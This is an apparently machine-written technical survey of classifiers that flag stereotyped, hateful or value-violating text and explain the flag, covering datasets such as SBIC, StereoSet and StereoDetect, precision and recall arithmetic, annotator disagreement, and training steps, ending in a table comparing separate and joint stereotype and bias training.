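# Classifiers that flag stereotyped or value-violating text and explain the flag

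## What the classifiers do and how they are scored

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into classes. Some classifiers decide whether a passage expresses a stereotype, attacks a social group or breaks a stated value or rule, and give a reason for the decision. Social media companies use them to find posts for moderators to review. Companies that run chatbots use them to screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers, and call a classifier used this way a guard model.

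The decision can be hard because the objectionable idea is often unstated. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, give the example of the post "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The post contains no insult and makes no direct claim about women, but most people who hear it infer that women candidates are less qualified, since otherwise hiring more of them would not require lower standards. That implied idea is a stereotype, an overgeneralised belief about the members of a social group.

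### What a system returns

The simplest systems return only a label, such as "contains a stereotype" or "does not contain a stereotype". A moderator who receives the hiring post with only a label has to work out why the system chose it.

Other systems also highlight words in the passage as the reason for the label. The research literature often calls these words a rationale. In the hiring post, they might be "lower our standards" and "women". For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab and asked annotators to highlight whatever justified calling a post hateful or offensive. The annotators highlighted about 5.5 of the 23 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an average post. For the dataset *X-MuTeST* (2026), annotators gave a 1 to each token that indicated hate and a 0 to every other token, so a post without hate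 has only zeros. Few datasets include highlighted words, so the experiments in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) use only two, one in English and one in Portuguese.

Highlighting works well for posts in which particular words are offensive. It is less useful for the hiring post, where each marked word is harmless by itself and the reader must still infer the stereotype. A written explanation, which is free text generated by a model, can state that inference: "The post treats hiring more women as a lowering of standards, which implies that women are less qualified." The core of the explanation is the implied statement, a short sentence that spells out the stereotype, in this case "women are less qualified". Sap and colleagues gathered implied statements from crowd workers for a collection of 44,671 posts, which produced about 34,000 distinct pairs of a group and a statement about it.

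*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes two intermediate forms of explanation, generic and structured. A generic explanation is the text of the policy rule that the post breaks, so it is the same for every post that breaks that rule. A structured explanation ties the rule to the specific post. For "immigrants are parasites", it tags "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. Free text is more flexible than either, but Calabrese and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed to identify the target, the author's intent or the abusive words.

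Moderators, authors and developers can all use these explanations. On a large platform, according to Calabrese and colleagues, an automatic system usually removes posts that it flags with high confidence immediately, and trained reviewers judge other suspected violations and decide appeals. An explanation helps a reviewer check the flag against the post. It also gives the person whose post was removed something specific to contest, and in some places the law requires platforms to give reasons. Developers can use explanations to find errors. For instance, some classifiers treat the mere mention of "gay", "black" or "muslim" as a sign of abuse, and developers can quickly spot this fault when an explanation highlights only the word "muslim" in a harmless sentence.

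### Hateful text, stereotyped text and violated values

Researchers have used much the same methods for three different targets, and a classifier built for one of them can do poorly on another.

Hateful text attacks people because of a group they belong to. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts a post as hateful if it promotes violence against a person or group, or directly attacks, abuses or threatens them, on the basis of a characteristic such as race or gender. It puts other insults and profanity in a separate class, "offensive". Under this scheme, "I hate women" is hateful and "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is offensive. Classifiers for toxic text usually flag rude or abusive language whether or not it concerns a group.

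A stereotype is a belief, and people can express it without hostility. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) follows the sociological distinction between prejudice (a negative attitude or emotion towards a group), stereotypes (beliefs about what its members are like) and discrimination (conduct that disadvantages them). Its examples of stereotypes include both "Women are naturally bad at driving" and "Asian people are good at math". Flattering stereotypes can also do harm, because a belief such as "all women are nurturing" imposes a role on the individual woman (*Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, 2021).

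*Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) defines a stereotype more exactly, as four parts (T, R, A, C): a target group T, a relation R, an attribute A and the community C that holds the belief. For "Asians are good at math", T is "Asians", R is "are", A is "good at math", and C might be the United States. The community matters because a generalisation that is common in one society may be unknown in another, so the sentence alone isn't enough to tell whether it is a stereotype.

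Hateful and stereotyped text overlap a good deal, but a hate-speech classifier can still miss most stereotypes. In *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024), models trained to score how stereotyped a sentence is gave higher scores to hateful comments than to the other comments in a set of 998. *Social Bias Probing* (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on 11,349 statements of harmful stereotypes, and the classifier flagged 974 of them, under 9%. That figure is not an error rate, because nobody had labelled the statements for hatefulness. The statements were also short summaries written by annotators, without the aggressive wording of the posts they came from.

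The remaining target is a value violation, a conflict between a text and a stated value, norm or rule, so the classifier needs both the text and the value as inputs. *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (Bang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) defines a value broadly, as a statement of any quality, standard of behaviour or belief that individuals or societies hold. For example, the correct label for a post that assigns certain jobs to men is "sexist" under the value "Men and women are equally capable for any role". The correct label becomes "non-sexist" under the opposing value, that biological differences make some roles more fitting for one sex, and "not applicable" under a value about something else.

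Bang and colleagues worked on sexism, but a value need not mention a social group. For example, a chatbot's operator may forbid instructions for making weapons. But if a platform's rules forbid posting stereotypes, every stereotyped post is also a violation.

### Encoders and generative language models

Developers mostly use two kinds of model for this task. One is the encoder, which takes in a whole passage and returns a list of numbers. Developers first train it on a large body of text with some of the words hidden, until it can predict the hidden words from the context on both sides, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in the late 2010s, is the best-known encoder, and RoBERTa and ModernBERT are later ones. To make a classifier, developers add a small layer that multiplies the encoder's numbers by a table of learned weights, giving one result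 for each class. The class with the largest result is the label. The system can also convert the results into a score between 0 and 1 for the property in question, and it flags the passage if the score exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5.

A generative language model, the kind behind current chatbots, writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it. A label is a word in the answer, and an explanation is the text before or after it. Such a model can also produce a score. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gets one by stopping the answer where the label is due and comparing the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word.

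Earlier comparisons of how well encoders and generative models label text, without explaining the label, were unfair because the models differed in size and training data. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, therefore trained matched pairs of the two types, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on the same data with nearly the same recipe. The encoders did better at classification and the generative models at producing text. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a generative model with 1 billion, even after the larger model was given extra training of the encoder's type. The largest models in the study had 1 billion parameters, so the result does not extend to the far larger generative models that companies now sell.

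Encoders also need less compute than generative models. An encoder needs one pass through its network per passage, whereas a generative model that writes T tokens before its label needs at least T + 1. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a roughly hundredfold difference between an encoder with 395 million parameters and a generative guard model with 1.24 billion that writes out its reasoning first.

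An encoder cannot write an explanation, so some developers pair encoders with a generative model. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) uses several encoders to vote on whether a sentence is stereotyped. GPT-4, which does not vote, then writes a short explanation for each sentence they flag.

### Precision, recall and the share of positives

Researchers score a classifier by running it on samples that people have already labelled. The positive class contains the samples labelled as having the property to be flagged, and the negative class contains all the others.

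Suppose 400 of a platform's 10,000 posts contain a stereotype, and its classifier flags 360 of them. Its recall, the share of stereotyped posts that it flags, is 360/400, or 90%. It also wrongly flags 480 of the other 9,600 posts, so its false-positive rate is 480/9,600, or 5%. Moderators therefore receive 840 flagged posts, of which only 360 contain a stereotype. Despite the high recall and low false-positive rate, precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 360/840, or about 43%.

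F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is about 0.58 in this example. As the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier with excellent recall and poor precision cannot have a high F1. Accuracy, the share of all posts labeled correctly, is 94.8% here but is nearly useless as a guide, because a program that never flagged anything would score 96%.

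Precision depends on how common positives are. If p is the share of positives, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F). In the table, R is 90% and F is 5% throughout, and only p changes.

| Positives among 10,000 posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 400 (4%) | 360 | 480 | 43% | 0.58 |
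| 70 (0.7%) | 63 | about 497 | 11% | 0.20 |

A test set that is half positive makes a classifier look excellent because it contains too few negatives to produce many false positives. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018), an early example, reports precision and recall of about 82% on equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets, but warns that in real life there may be thousands of safe tweets for every hateful one. Those figures imply a false-positive rate near 18%. With a thousand safe tweets per hateful one, about one flag in 216 would be right.

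The bottom row of the table uses a real frequency. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, and on average 0.7% were hateful. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports a share of 0.16% for Nigerian Twitter, compared with 31% in the usual English hate-speech datasets. Tonneau and colleagues then tested publicly available classifiers by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The classifiers averaged 87.2% on short test cases written to probe known difficulties, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The low score on random tweets was due partly to the rarity of hateful tweets and partly to the classifiers confusing offensive tweets with hateful ones. These classifiers date from 2024 or earlier and newer models may do better, but the arithmetic in the table holds for any classifier.

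A platform that needs to limit wrong flags can raise the threshold, but this lowers recall. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures how much recall remains. The tester chooses a limit, such as 1%, sets the threshold so that no more than 1% of negatives score above it, and reports the recall at that threshold. In the example, this allows 96 wrong flags instead of 480.

The measure can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in an ordinary score. Chegini and colleagues tested a generative safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before the label. At the standard threshold, its recall averaged 76.9% over nine test sets, with a false-positive rate of 15.3%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall dropped to 13.8%, because many of its wrong flags had scores as high as its correct ones. On the 10,000 posts, those rates would produce 308 correct and 1,469 wrong flags at the standard threshold,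 and 55 correct and 96 wrong at the strict one. On XSTest, one of the nine sets, recall fell from 97.4% to zero.

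## What the positive and negative classes stand for

Each label in a dataset is the answer that particular people gave to one question. Asking a different question, or asking different people, can move the same post from the positive class to the negative class, which changes the same classifier's score on the dataset.

### The questions behind SBIC

Sap and colleagues collected their implied statements through a longer questionnaire and released all the answers as the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). Crowd workers read a post and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it could be considered "offensive to anyone". Sap and colleagues chose this broad wording because earlier research had found that it catches more of the offensive posts. The workers also judged whether the author meant to offend and whether the post was sexual. If they thought the post might be offensive, they said whether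 it targeted a social group or only an individual. For each group they named, they wrote two to four stereotypes that the post conveyed. Finally, they guessed whether the author belonged to one of those groups.

Whether a post is positive depends on which question defines the positive class, as two posts from the corpus show. In one, the writer uses a pun to complain of being unable to pronounce the names of Korean artists. The corpus labels this post as offensive, not meant to offend, and targeting a group, with the implied statement that Korean people "have weird names". In the other, the writer calls someone a moron after months of annoyance. The corpus labels this post as offensive and meant to offend, but not as targeting a group. Both posts are positive if the positive class is "offensive", but only the insult is positive if the class is "meant to offend", and only the complaint about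 names is positive if the class is "targets a group".

Two classifiers trained on SBIC may therefore detect different things. *Adaptive Prompting* (Spliethöver, Knebler et al., 2025) counts a post as biased only if it is offensive towards a specific social group, so its F1 on SBIC is not comparable with an F1 for offensiveness in general. None of these classes is quite the same as "contains a stereotype" either. Workers who judged a post inoffensive were not asked about stereotypes, so a flattering stereotype such as "Asian people are good at math" could go unrecorded.

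Sap and colleagues took the 44,671 posts from places where they expected to find offensive material, since toxic posts make up less than 4% of ordinary online content. About 16,700 were tweets from three existing datasets of abusive language. Another 15,900 were from Reddit, mostly from forums for deliberately offensive jokes, with about 2,000 possible microaggressions (subtle slights). The remaining 12,000 came from Gab, the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and two banned Reddit forums. Three workers judged whether each post was offensive, and because the posts were selected this way, 44.8% of their answers were positive.

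All the workers lived in the United States or Canada. They were 82% White, 4% Black, 4% Hispanic and 4% Asian. Women made up 55%, and the average age was 36.

Two workers who judged the same post agreed about its offensiveness 76% of the time, but some of that agreement would have arisen by chance. If each worker had answered yes at random 44.8% of the time and no otherwise, they would have agreed on 0.448² + 0.552², or 50.5%, of posts. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (76 − 50.5) / (100 − 50.5), or about 0.51, which matches the value that Sap and colleagues report. Workers agreed 94% of the time on whether the post's author belonged to the targeted group, but alpha was only 0.17 because almost all the answers were no, which made chance agreement high.

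These figures also affect how to read a classifier's score, because a classifier that matched one worker's answers perfectly would still disagree with another worker on about a quarter of the posts.

### How stereotype datasets build their classes

SBIC's workers labelled existing posts. For the best-known stereotype datasets, crowd workers wrote the sentences themselves, to test language models rather than to train detectors.

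*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) tests whether a language model assigns higher probability to stereotypes than to their opposites. Workers in the United States wrote sets of three texts that share a context. In one set, the context is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" and the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". "Soft" completes a stereotype, while "determined" completes an anti-stereotype, a generalisation that people in that society would not expect to hear about the group. "Fish" makes the sentence meaningless and is included to test the model's basic language ability. In other sets, the context is a full sentence and the options are follow-up sentences. For example, a sentence introducing an Arab man can be followed by a statement that he is probably a terrorist, a statement that he is a pacifist, or "My dog wants a walk".

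Five more workers then sorted each set's options into the three types. Nadeem and colleagues kept the 83% of sets on which at least three of the five agreed, leaving 16,995 sets about gender, profession, race and religion. They chose not to release a training set.

Other researchers have since turned StereoSet into classification data, which means deciding how to handle its three kinds of text. Spliethöver and colleagues label the stereotypical texts "biased" and both the anti-stereotypical and meaningless ones "not biased". "Girls tend to be more determined than boys" therefore counts as not biased, although it is as sweeping a claim about girls as the stereotype. If the data include all three versions of every text, half of the negatives are meaningless, and a classifier can get those right by recognising nonsense.

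*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) pairs sentences that make the same claim about different groups, whereas StereoSet keeps the group and varies the claim. One pair consists of "Fat people can never really be attractive" and the same sentence about thin people. In each pair, one sentence is about a group historically disadvantaged in the United States and the other is about an advantaged group. Workers wrote 2,000 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including race, age and disability. Five other workers checked each pair, and 1,508 passed. In about 85% of these, the sentence about the disadvantaged group expresses a stereotype, and in the rest it contradicts one.

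These pairs make poor training data for a classifier. If a positive and a negative example differ only in that one says "fat people" and the other "thin people", the classifier can succeed by treating any mention of a disadvantaged group as a sign of a stereotype. Classifiers that react to the word "muslim" already show this fault. Nangia and colleagues collected the pairs only as test data and knew of no straightforward way to train on them.

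The Multi-Grain Stereotype Dataset (MGSD) combines StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs into 51,867 training and test samples. Shejole and Bhattacharyya tested a public classifier trained on it and found that it labelled "My dog is cute" as a gender stereotype. A classifier trained on an extended version, EMGSD, flagged "Humans eat food" and "Man went to the mosque". No moderator would make these errors, but a few hand-picked sentences cannot show how common they are.

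Some of the problems come from the original sentences. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) examined what StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and similar datasets measure, and found faults in both their concept of a stereotype and the way their sentences are written. Shejole and Bhattacharyya draw on this critique when they object that the datasets do not tie their stereotypes to any harm or offence. In one StereoSet example, the stereotype is that Bengalis eat rice and fish every day, and the anti-stereotype is that they are "not artistic at all". It is unclear what harm the first sentence does, and the second is more insulting, so a model's preference between them reveals little about prejudice.

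Many of the anti-stereotypes merely negate the stereotype or say something irrelevant about the group, and some are true, according to *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025), which describes work by Blodgett and colleagues. *Reinforcement Guided Multi-Task Learning Framework for Low-Resource Stereotype Detection* (2022) adds that most are contrived and unlikely to occur in ordinary conversation, so annotators for that study also labelled text from real Reddit discussions.

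Shejole and Bhattacharyya tried to repair the data with StereoDetect, a dataset of 9,112 sentences in five classes of roughly equal size:

- stereotypes
- anti-stereotypes
- neutral sentences that name a social group
- neutral sentences that do not
- "bias", which covers judgements about people as well as general claims about groups

Many StereoSet sentences were rewritten by hand. One original text, "the creepy people are usually in the movie business", makes a claim about creepy people. The corrected version makes a claim about producers, saying that they are usually creepy towards their coworkers. The neutral sentences that name a group are facts from Wikipedia and false versions of those facts, which GPT-4o wrote without generalising about the group. A neutral sentence was kept only if all three annotators agreed on it.

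A model trained on StereoDetect reached an F1 of 0.90 for stereotypes on the StereoDetect test set, compared with 0.43 for the MGSD classifier and 0.50 for the EMGSD classifier. The gap overstates the difference in quality, because the winning model had trained on sentences from the same source as the test set and the datasets define the positive class differently. In StereoSet, a follow-up sentence calling an Arab man a probable terrorist is a stereotype. Shejole and Bhattacharyya would call it stereotypical bias, because it applies a belief about a group to one person. A classifier that learned StereoSet's definition would therefore make an error on StereoDetect by flagging such a sentence as a stereotype.

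In an independent test, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, ran an EMGSD classifier on 237 simple StereoSet texts and on 134 sentences from a collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. Its accuracy was 93.4% on StereoSet, which was part of its training data, and 58.2% on the other sentences. The researchers had picked those sentences partly by how much existing classifiers agreed on them, so 58.2% does not estimate accuracy on web text in general. Still, the gap shows that a high score on StereoSet is a poor guide to performance on text that wasn't written for a test.

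### What the negative class can contain

No dataset can include every kind of text that lacks the property, and the kinds a developer leaves out determine which mistakes the classifier can learn. Hard negatives, which look like positives, matter most. The table lists typical kinds of negatives for a stereotype detector.

| Kind of negative | Example | What a model may wrongly learn without it |
|---|---|---|
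| Neutral text with no group | "Apple is a fruit" | Any plain general statement is a stereotype |
| Neutral text that names a group | "Man went to the mosque" | Naming a group is stereotyping it |
| Anti-stereotype | "Football players are weak" | Every generalisation about a group is a stereotype |
| Insult with no group target | "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" | Rude words are evidence of a stereotype |
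| Counterspeech | "It's a myth that women can't drive" | Repeating a stereotype means agreeing with it |
| Quotation | "He told me women can't drive, so I left" | The writer holds every belief in the text |
| Reclaimed slur | A gay man's friendly use of a slur among gay friends | A slur means the same whoever uses it |
| True statistic | "Most nurses in the United States are women" | Any link between a group and a trait is a stereotype |

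Shejole and Bhattacharyya say that earlier stereotype datasets lacked neutral sentences that name a group, which may explain the error about the man who went to the mosque. Their solution may have introduced a different shortcut. The neutral facts come from Wikipedia and most of the stereotypes come from crowd workers, so a model could partly tell them apart by style.

The results on StereoDetect are consistent with that worry, although the neutral sentences may just be easier to classify. A BERT encoder trained on the dataset had an average F1 of 0.85 over the five classes, but only 0.58 on stereotypes and 0.76 on anti-stereotypes. Its F1 on the other three classes must therefore have averaged about 0.96. A classifier can thus have a high average score while doing badly on stereotypes, the one class it is meant to find.

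Anti-stereotypes are hard to classify because their wording does little to distinguish them from stereotypes. "Football players are weak" and "Football players are strong" are equally sweeping, and telling which is the stereotype requires knowing what people commonly believe about football players. Shejole and Bhattacharyya tested three generative models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on this task without training them for it. Even with instructions to reason step by step, the best had an F1 of 0.45 on anti-stereotypes, and the worst had 0.01. The models often mistook anti-stereotypes for stereotypes or neutral statements. Larger current models may do better. A platform that objects to all sweeping claims about groups could avoid having to separate anti-stereotypes from stereotypes by putting both in the positive class.

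Counterspeech and quotation cause a different difficulty because they repeat the stereotype's words. Suppose a classifier flags "It's a myth that women can't drive" and highlights "women" and "can't drive". A moderator who looks only at the highlighted words sees an apparently good reason for the flag, because the highlights leave out "myth", the word that makes the sentence a negative. A written explanation could make the error easier to spot if it said that the author believes women can't drive, which plainly contradicts the post.

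The text may not show whether a reclaimed slur is friendly or hostile, because that can depend on whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets. SBIC's workers had to guess this from the post alone. They thought the author likely belonged to the group in only 4.6% of their answers, and their low agreement (an alpha of 0.17) suggests that the posts gave them little evidence. A classifier would need information about the author or the conversation, which more training samples would not supply.

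A true statistic such as "Most nurses are women" differs from a stereotype because it describes who works in a profession without asserting that women are suited to it. StereoDetect includes facts of this kind, some from US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. The boundary is less clear outside a dataset, because people can use an accurate figure to insinuate something about a group. Annotators who judge the literal sentence could then label it differently from those who judge what it implies, even though both followed their instructions.

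### When annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree even on a clear question about a single post. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should decide beforehand whether they want this disagreement. In what they call prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the same written rule, and a disagreement means someone made a mistake or the rule is unclear. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, and a disagreement may be a real difference of belief that developers ought to preserve in the dataset.

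They demonstrated the difference with 200 tweets and 60 annotators, split randomly into three groups of 20. The first group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?". The second received detailed guidelines and said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. The table shows how often annotators agreed, along with Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement.

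| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Giving annotators a short definition did no better than asking for their opinions. Those who had only the definition seem to have filled its gaps with their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as annotators who were asked for opinions. SBIC falls between the two approaches. Its workers judged what might offend "anyone" rather than what offended them personally, but they had no detailed rule for deciding this.

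Most datasets then reduce the answers for each post to a single label by majority vote. If two of three annotators call a post offensive, it receives the same label as a post on which all three agree, so the classifier is trained without any record of the disagreement. This does little harm if one annotator made a mistake, but more if a group of people consistently sees things differently. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to rate random comments as toxic.

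Such views can easily disappear in SBIC because few of its workers are Black. If three workers were drawn at random from a pool that is 4% Black, the chance of including at least one Black worker would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, and the chance of a Black majority would be less than 0.5%. A view held only by Black workers would therefore almost never win the vote, even on posts about Black people. These are rough estimates, since real assignments were not random draws and some workers label many more posts than others.

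Researchers use several methods to preserve disagreement among annotators. Some train a model to predict each annotator's answer separately, and Röttger and colleagues report that such models have beaten ordinary ones even at predicting the majority label. Others group annotators by background or by how they vote. A further method trains the model on the split itself, so that a post flagged by two of three annotators has a target of 0.67 instead of 1. In "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer specifies the make-up of a jury and the model predicts how that jury would vote. This makes the choice of whose opinion counts explicit, whereas majority voting hides it.

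All of these methods need many answers per post to be reliable, and answers cost money. One study that Röttger and colleagues mention gathered toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Written rules have drawbacks too. Facebook's guidelines for moderators were 300 pages long when they leaked in 2021, and even rules of that length leave some cases to personal judgement. Somebody must also decide which belief the rules express, and annotators can agree very closely while applying a biased rule.

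Prescriptive labels are the better fit for a platform that enforces a policy, because its classifier has to apply the same policy to everyone. They also let the platform explain a flag by naming the rule that the post breaks. If the labels instead reflect the majority's personal opinions, the platform can truthfully say only that most of a certain group of people would probably find the post offensive, which is a weaker reason to give someone whose post has been removed.

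### Scoring the strength of a stereotype

A yes or no label also treats a mild stereotype the same as an extreme one. SBIC's "maybe" label helps slightly. Annotators for *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* instead compared four CrowS-Pairs sentences at a time and picked the most and least stereotyped. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each sentence. People often find it easier to compare sentences than to place each one on a scale, but the scores come without explanations of why a sentence is stereotyped.

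Görge and colleagues looked for reasons in the grammar, using a theory of how language passes on stereotypes. According to the theory, some wording makes a group seem more uniform and its traits more permanent. For example, "Women can't drive in the rain" uses a noun for the whole group and describes a lasting trait. "She is female and can't drive in the rain" is about one person and mentions her sex with an adjective, so the theory predicts a weaker effect.

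The method has three steps:

1. A generative language model fills in a form about the sentence. It states whether the sentence refers to a social group, whether the word for the group is negative, whether the claim covers the whole group or an individual, whether it describes a lasting trait or a single event, and whether the sentence gives an explanation for the behaviour.
2. If the sentence refers to no group, the score is 0.
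3. Otherwise, the score is a weighted sum of the answers, b₀ + b₁A₁ + … + bₙAₙ, where each A is an answer from the form, coded as 0 or 1, and each b is its weight.

To find the weights, Görge and colleagues labelled 100 stereotyped sentences from CrowS-Pairs by hand and fitted the sum to the human scores. The score depended most on how far the claim generalised about the group. When the language model Llama-3.3-70B filled in the form for 483 further sentences, the result differed from the human score by 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most scores in the original sample lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so even a program that gave every sentence 0.5 would usually have been off by less than 0.2.

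Scores based on grammar also miss much of what makes a stereotype harmful. The stereotypes that Black people do not get into nature much and that they will steal anything both received 0.629 because they have the same grammatical form, while their human scores were 0.608 and 0.680. But the human rankings are sometimes odd too, as a sentence calling all Black people thugs scored only 0.537, lower than the one about nature.

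The later pipeline by Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues uses the score to remove stereotypes from text that other developers will use to train language models. The pipeline first uses a word list to find sentences that mention a relevant group. A small language model then flags possible stereotypes, and a larger one fills in the form for those. The form now includes a question about whether the claim itself is positive or negative, which brings the score closer to human rankings. The pipeline deletes any sentence whose score exceeds a threshold. In a collection with about 510,000 sentences that mentioned men or women, it removed 13,452, or 2.6%.

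On the 134 sentences from web pages, news and Wikipedia, adding the strength score raised accuracy from 68.7% to 79.9%. The researchers reported the result at the threshold that worked best on that same sample, so the gain is probably somewhat smaller on new text. On the simple StereoSet texts, the score made no difference. The researchers also had people check 150 sentences about age that the small model had flagged. At the best threshold, precision was about 62% and recall 64.5%. The pipeline still flagged many harmless sentences, and it had trouble with negated stereotypes, which resemble the counterspeech in the table above. Görge and colleagues accept these errors because losing some harmless sentences from a large training collection does little harm, but on a social media platform each such error could remove somebody's post.

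The completed form can also serve as an explanation. The score is a weighted sum, so the answers and their weights show exactly how it was calculated, though not why the language model gave those answers. A moderator could learn from the form that a post makes a negative claim about the lasting traits of a whole group. The form would not state an implied stereotype, such as the one in the post about lowering standards to hire more women.

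## Training a detector on labels alone

A developer needs only labeled passages to train a detector that returns just a label. Training adjusts the weights of both the encoder and the small layer added to it.

### One training step

An encoder turns a passage into a long vector (a list of numbers). RoBERTa-large uses 1,024 numbers, but the example below uses only two so that the whole step fits on the page.

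1. The encoder reads the passage and returns the vector h = (1.0, 0.5).
2. The added layer has one row of weights for each class. The positive row, (0.8, 0.8), gives a score of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2. The negative row, (0.1, 0.2), gives 0.2.
3. The softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities. For the positive class, p = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.2) = 3.32 / 4.54, or 0.73. The negative class gets the remaining 0.27.
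4. The cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the prediction is. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the sample is positive, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If it is negative, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31.
5. The training program changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. In the positive row, the new weight is the old weight − η(p − y)h, where y is 1 for a positive sample and 0 for a negative one, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The negative row changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

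Suppose the sample is negative and η is 0.1. The positive row falls to (0.73, 0.76) and the negative row rises to (0.17, 0.24). The same passage would then get scores of 1.11 and 0.29, a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 1.18. If the sample had been positive, p − y would have been −0.27 instead of 0.73, so the weights would have moved less and in the opposite direction.

The program also carries the correction back through the encoder, which changes the vector that the passage produces. Real learning rates are far smaller than 0.1, and each update averages the loss over a batch of samples. After several passes through the data, the detector has weights that predict the labels well, but the training calculation never uses the reasons for those labels.

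### Class weights and the threshold

If positives are rare, negatives dominate the average loss, and a model can reduce it a lot by giving every text a low score. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *HateCheck* when they trained BERT on two Twitter datasets in which 5.8% and 5.0% of posts were hateful. They used class weights, which multiply each sample's loss by a number that depends on its class.

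One common rule weights each class's loss by 1 / (2 × the class's share of the data). With 5% positives, the loss on a positive counts 10 times and the loss on a negative about 0.53 times, a ratio of 19 to 1. The two classes then have equal total weight in training.

Class weights also change what the score means. If positives are weighted 19 times as heavily as negatives, a well-fitted model gives a passage with a true probability q of being positive a score of 19q / (19q + 1 − q). A passage with a 5% chance of being positive therefore scores 0.5. Reading that score as a probability gives an estimate ten times too high, and there is no particular reason to set the threshold at 0.5.

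Developers can instead choose the threshold on held-out data, which are labelled samples not used to adjust the weights. Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 posts, 50 of them positive, and the developer tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Flags | Correct flags | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 45 | 90% | 41% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 40 | 80% | 57% | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 30 | 60% | 86% | 0.71 |

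A threshold of 0.8 gives the best F1, but a platform that must find at least 80% of the positives would choose 0.5. The developer should then measure final performance on a third set, because the chosen threshold is partly fitted to chance patterns in the data used to choose it. Röttger and colleagues split each dataset 80/10/10 for this reason. The held-out posts should also contain about the same share of positives as the platform's traffic, or precision on the platform will differ from the precision in the table.

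### Learning stereotype and bias labels together

An encoder can feed more than one output layer, so a developer can train it on two kinds of label at once. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tests whether this helps. For its dataset, StereoBias, three annotators relabelled 5,012 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for both stereotype and bias. In this dataset, bias means prejudicial or unfair discrimination for or against a person, group or idea.

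The stereotype and bias labels often differ. "Women don't know how to drive" counts as a stereotype but not as bias, while a sentence that calls one woman "a fat slob" counts as bias but not as a stereotype. Annotators agreed more on stereotypes (Fleiss' kappa of 0.77) than on bias (0.62).

Tomar and colleagues trained three encoders and three generative models, first on each label separately and then on both together, using a shared network with two output layers. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes.

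| Model | Bias, separate | Bias, joint | Stereotype, separate | Stereotype, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.896 | 0.891 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 0.723 | 0.740 | 0.886 | 0.875 |
| BERT-large | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.881 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.832 |
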